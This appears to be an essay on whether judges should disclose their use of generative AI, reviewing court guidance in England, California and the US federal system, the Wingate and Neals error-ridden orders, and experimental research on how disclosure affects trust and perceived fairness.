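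In 2023 Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, volunteered in public remarks that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he already knew and had put the answer in a judgment. He called the tool "jolly useful". Remarks like these reach newspaper readers, but the parties may never connect them with their own case.

In October 2025, two American federal judges told Senator Charles Grassley, in letters answering his questions, that their chambers had used AI in preparing orders that contained errors. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools in July, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* recounts. His order referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case. An order from Julien Neals of New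 Jersey quoted passages that did not exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). Both judges withdrew their orders after litigants pointed out the errors.

Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that an early draft had gone out without the usual review. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT "without authorization, without disclosure", and against his chambers' policy, FedScoop reported. If Neals did not know about the ChatGPT research when he issued the order, he could not have disclosed it, even if the rules required him to.

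Litigants caught these errors because anyone can look up a quotation. They would have had much more trouble noticing that a fluent draft left out their best argument. The cases that become public therefore involve careless use of AI far more often than careful use, so people who hear about judges and AI mainly through those cases will think judges' use of AI is worse than it is on average.

### What the rules ask of judges

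Judges in England and Wales usually don't have to disclose that they used AI. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), they are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. They must read the underlying documents themselves, check any information they get from an AI tool, and take personal responsibility for what they issue in their name. The guidance advises against using AI for legal research that a judge can't verify independently. Lawyers who use AI responsibly also have no general duty to disclose it, though this depends on context.

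California requires courts to disclose some uses of generative AI, but the requirement mostly doesn't cover rulings. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) introduced a rule, in force since September 2025, that courts allowing generative AI must adopt a policy on it. The policy must require a label on any work for the public that "consists entirely of generative AI outputs", and the label must name the system and describe how the court used it. The rule covers court staff, but it covers judges only for work other than deciding cases. A separate standard for judges who are deciding cases provides only that they "should consider whether to disclose" AI used to create content for the public.

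A California court must label an AI-made poster about jury service, but a judge can publish a ruling with long AI-written passages and no label after considering whether to label it. An earlier draft of the guidelines, from February 2025, went further and asked for disclosure when AI had produced a "substantial" portion of a public document, according to Bloomberg Law's *California State Courts Given Model Policy for Generative AI Use* (2025).

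The Administrative Office of the US Courts sent the federal courts interim guidance on July 31, 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. It recommends that people who use AI consider "whether the use of AI should be disclosed", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The two judges made their own changes. Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft, with printed copies of all cited cases attached, and Neals put in writing a ban on AI drafting. These steps should catch errors, but neither judge's new procedure includes telling the parties anything about AI. Grassley has since called for formal federal rules.

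None of these three systems requires a judge to disclose AI assistance in an ordinary ruling, so any evidence about mandatory disclosure by judges has to come from hypothetical cases or from other professions.

### The same decision from a different source

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asked 264 people online to rate the fairness of a legal decision attributed to a human, an AI system or both together. Participants rated the AI judge significantly lower on procedural fairness and on interactional fairness, meaning how a decision-maker treats people and explains things to them. They rated the hybrid much like the human.

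A sample of 264 could easily miss a modest penalty for the hybrid. If the researchers divided participants equally, each group had 88 people, and the margin of error for comparing two groups, measured in standard deviations, was:

1.96 × √(2/88) ≈ 0.30

If the ratings varied as much as in the 2021 bail experiment by Chen and colleagues, that is about 0.53 points on a seven-point scale. The gap between human and algorithm in that experiment was 0.58 points. So even if the hybrid and the human had received identical average ratings, we could not rule out a penalty nearly as large as the one for removing the human. If the true penalty were a d of 0.2, about what Fine and colleagues found for a judge who consulted AI, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

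The result is believable mainly because Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger 2026 study. But it does not measure the effect of disclosure, because the researchers told every group where the decision came from, whereas a judge who doesn't disclose AI use leaves readers to guess.

The closest known experiment kept the ruling's text the same and changed the account of how the court produced it. Avery first reported the design in *AI and the Erosion of Law’s Moral Authority* and summarises it in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026). A court interprets a rule about the use of a public park. In one version, it relies only on its own deliberation. In another, it uses AI for research. In the third, an AI system does the research and drafts the opinion, and the court merely approves the result.

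When participants were told that AI had drafted the opinion, they thought it had significantly less moral authority, was less able to shape moral beliefs and was less connected to what society accepts. Ratings also fell when AI had been used only for research, but by less. The ruling's wording was the same each time, so its quality can't explain the difference. Avery found a similar pattern for statutes.

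The court in Avery's study lost some moral authority when it used AI for research, but the Kenyan court lost no legitimacy. Avery's study, like the experiment by Fine and colleagues, compared AI help with no help at all, so some of the effect may be a penalty for getting help from anyone.

Avery's experiment still doesn't quite test disclosure. Participants learned about the AI from the description of the case, so they couldn't credit the court for being open about it. Those in the comparison group also knew that the court had relied on its own deliberation, which readers of a real ruling don't know. A direct test would compare reactions to the same ruling with and without a sentence in which the judge discloses using AI.

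The difference in that test could be smaller than Avery's. Suppose that learning a judge used AI lowers the ruling's rating by 10 points among people who had assumed the judge didn't. If 40% of readers already assume that judges use AI, a ruling that doesn't mention AI is already rated 4 points lower on average, and disclosure lowers the rating by only 6 more. On this reasoning, disclosure will lower ratings less as AI use becomes common knowledge, though evidence from other occupations suggests that it might not.

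### Disclosure outside the courts

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI, including professors, supervisors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds. In all thirteen, people had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not. This loss of trust occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not people already knew that AI was involved. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

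According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust in people who disclosed using AI fell even when they said that they had used it only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed their use of AI.

It might seem to follow that honesty is the safer policy, but that depends on the chance of exposure. Someone who cares only about being trusted does better by keeping quiet whenever:

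chance of exposure × loss if exposed < loss from disclosing

In an invented example where disclosure lowers trust in a judge by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 16, silence preserves more trust on average until the chance of exposure passes 62.5%. If exposure lowers trust by 50 points, the threshold falls to 20%. A judge who checks every citation faces a low chance of exposure, so the judges who use AI most carefully have the least self-interest in disclosing it. An unenforced disclosure rule would not change this much. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (The Conversation, 2025) suggests that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a mandatory policy if the organisation enforces it strictly.

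A follow-up study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), offers an explanation for the penalty, based on written interviews followed by a vignette experiment. Disclosing AI use made a person's way of working seem less typical, the person less committed to the job, and the work less authentically theirs. Together these impressions accounted statistically for the loss of trust. As with Ozer and colleagues' estimate for abdication, the experiment randomly assigned only the disclosure, not the impressions that followed it.

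All three impressions could apply to a judge. The third is close to abdication, because a party who reads that AI helped write a ruling may doubt that the reasons are the judge's own. The penalty could also be larger in court if people expect judges, more than other professionals, to use their own judgment.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect for judges. In these studies, trust means willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else's actions. A client who distrusts an analyst can hire another, but a litigant can't choose a different judge and may accept a ruling as legitimate without much trust in the judge. Judges also publish reasons that a higher court can check. Of the roles tested, professor is probably the closest to judge, because professors have authority over students who did not choose how to be assessed.

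The finding about human review is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence on courts. Human review did not prevent the loss of trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, yet in the hybrid procedure a judge's review closed the fairness gap for most people. This may be because an employee who uses AI seems to be taking a private shortcut, while a judge who reviews an official recommendation is following the court's procedure. If so, disclosing a tool that the court has approved should reduce trust in a judge less than disclosing a chatbot the judge chose alone. Nobody appears to have tested this.

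Disclosure itself has been tested more in journalism than in courts. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one, for both low and high AI involvement. It found that some but not all of the disclosures lowered trust. About two-thirds of participants wanted the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted to be able to see more on request. A court could offer both by putting a one-sentence disclosure in the ruling and the full record of prompts in the case file.

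### Do reasons help?

A ruling normally explains why one side won, and that explanation might reassure people who learn that a machine was involved. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how reasons affect the perceived fairness of decisions by public authorities. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about a refugee's request to move to another reception centre, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application for a master's course. The sample matched the population by age, gender and education.

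Each letter either had an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. The researchers also varied the reasons, using five versions:

- No reasons.
- An empty reason, which said only that the decision followed the applicable regulations.
- The general rule, such as how the authority allocates daycare places.
- The rule plus what would have changed the result, such as applying to daycare centres further away.
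- The rule plus the cause in this case, such as no free place at the centres the mother had chosen.

Participants rated on seven-point scales how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised that average compared with a letter that gave none. The last column shows how far the automated decision still scored below the human one. All figures are adjusted for participants' age, gender, education and parenthood.

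| Reasons in the letter | Rise, human decision | Rise, automated decision | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty reason | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| What would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Cause in this case | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

Reasons about the individual case helped both kinds of decision, but they helped automated ones more and closed roughly two-thirds of the gap. An automated decision that explained the cause scored about 0.64 points higher than a human decision with no explanation:

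1.21 − 0.58 ≈ 0.64 (before rounding)

In the refugee and university cases, the remaining gap was not statistically significant. In the daycare case, it was still 0.26 to 0.36 points, depending on the kind of reason. Henning and Langenbach later published the study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, but the figures here are from the May 2024 version.

Every automated letter disclosed the automation, so the results suggest that a public body can disclose its use of automation and still recover most of the loss in perceived fairness by explaining the case properly. But the two fairness ratings were so closely correlated (0.88) that participants may not have separated the process from the result. The letters also came from administrators, and the experiment included no judge and no official who took advice from an algorithm.

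Even an empty reason, one that told people nothing, raised their rating of a human decision by 0.40 points, about as much as stating the actual rule. In the university case, it raised the rating of a human decision as much as a full explanation did. A court could therefore gain approval with boilerplate reasons, much as it could with the nominal review in human-washing.

Judges face a harder problem because AI may have written the reasons. A detailed explanation reassures people partly because it seems to show that someone thought about the case, so readers may discount it if a judge discloses that a model drafted it. Avery's participants gave a judicial opinion less moral authority once they knew that AI had drafted it, even though it gave full reasons. Henning and Langenbach's automated letters show that explanations can still benefit machine-made decisions. It is unclear whether a disclosed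 AI draft keeps more of that benefit than it loses.

### The case for disclosure

Even if disclosure reduces trust, parties can't contest a judge's use of AI unless they know about it. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) gives the example of a judge who asks a model what the parties to a contract would have wanted on a point the contract doesn't cover. The judge has in effect commissioned an expert report that no party can cross-examine. *Generative Gap Filling* argues that the judge should tell the parties beforehand and disclose the model, version, prompt and settings, or pass the task to a neutral expert.

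These details matter because a judge can choose among many models and word the question in many ways. A party who sees the prompt can argue that it was slanted, or run it again and show that the answer changes. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) makes a similar case about using models to estimate what a reasonable person would think. It suggests the federal rule on court-appointed experts as a framework, because that rule already lets parties challenge an expert neither of them chose.

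The timing of disclosure makes a large difference. Parties who learn of the query before the ruling can respond to it, but if they first read about it in the ruling, they can only appeal, which costs money and may fail for unrelated reasons. Newsom disclosed his queries in his opinions, so scholars could examine the method, but the parties could not dispute the chatbots' answers before the court decided.

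If people accept a ruling only because they don't know how the court produced it, their acceptance is poor evidence that the process deserves it. Schilke and Reimann's finding that disclosing AI use reduces trust doesn't weaken this argument for disclosure, since a court may have a duty to disclose even if it loses trust by doing so. The loss of trust may even be informative, because people who object to AI-drafted rulings can press courts to stop issuing them only if they know the rulings exist.

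### The case against disclosing everything

A duty to disclose all AI use would cover too much. The English guidance points out that AI already completes search queries and predicts text, and that lawyers have long used it to sort documents. Inconsistent answers in the survey of federal judges suggest that some judges may not think of such features as AI. If every ruling carried the same label, readers could not tell from it whether the judge had accepted a spelling correction or let a model write the analysis.

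The absence of a label can also mislead. Readers may assume an unlabelled ruling was written without AI when the judge forgot to disclose it, misunderstood the rule or, as Neals reported of his intern, had an assistant who did not mention using it. Glavina's *How Much AI in Courts is Too Much?* describes informal use by European judges and clerks as "shadow AI use". A duty to disclose would not necessarily reveal it. Schilke and Reimann warn that if disclosure reduces trust, it can encourage people to hide their AI use and most hurt those who comply, even when their work is just as good. A judge who discloses an AI summary and has checked it carefully could therefore be trusted less than one who used AI carelessly and did not disclose it.

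Courts don't usually ask judges to list their other sources of help. A clerk may write the first draft of an opinion without the ruling mentioning it, and the English guidance treats AI as one more kind of preparatory work. The comparison is fair when AI tidies prose or finds a case that the judge then reads, but it is weaker when AI supplies new information about the dispute, because a judge who privately got that information from a human expert would also have to let the parties respond.

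That suggests basing the duty to disclose on what the AI contributed, not on how much text it produced. California's test for labels is whether a work consists entirely of AI output. This test would cover a harmless poster but miss a single query that settled the meaning of a disputed word, even though that query could decide the case. A narrower duty could require judges to tell the parties whenever a model supplies evidence, facts or an answer to a contested question, but exempt transcription, spelling correction and searches whose results the judge has read. Drafting is harder to classify because a draft may contain no new evidence for a party to contest, yet Avery's participants cared more about AI drafting than about AI research.
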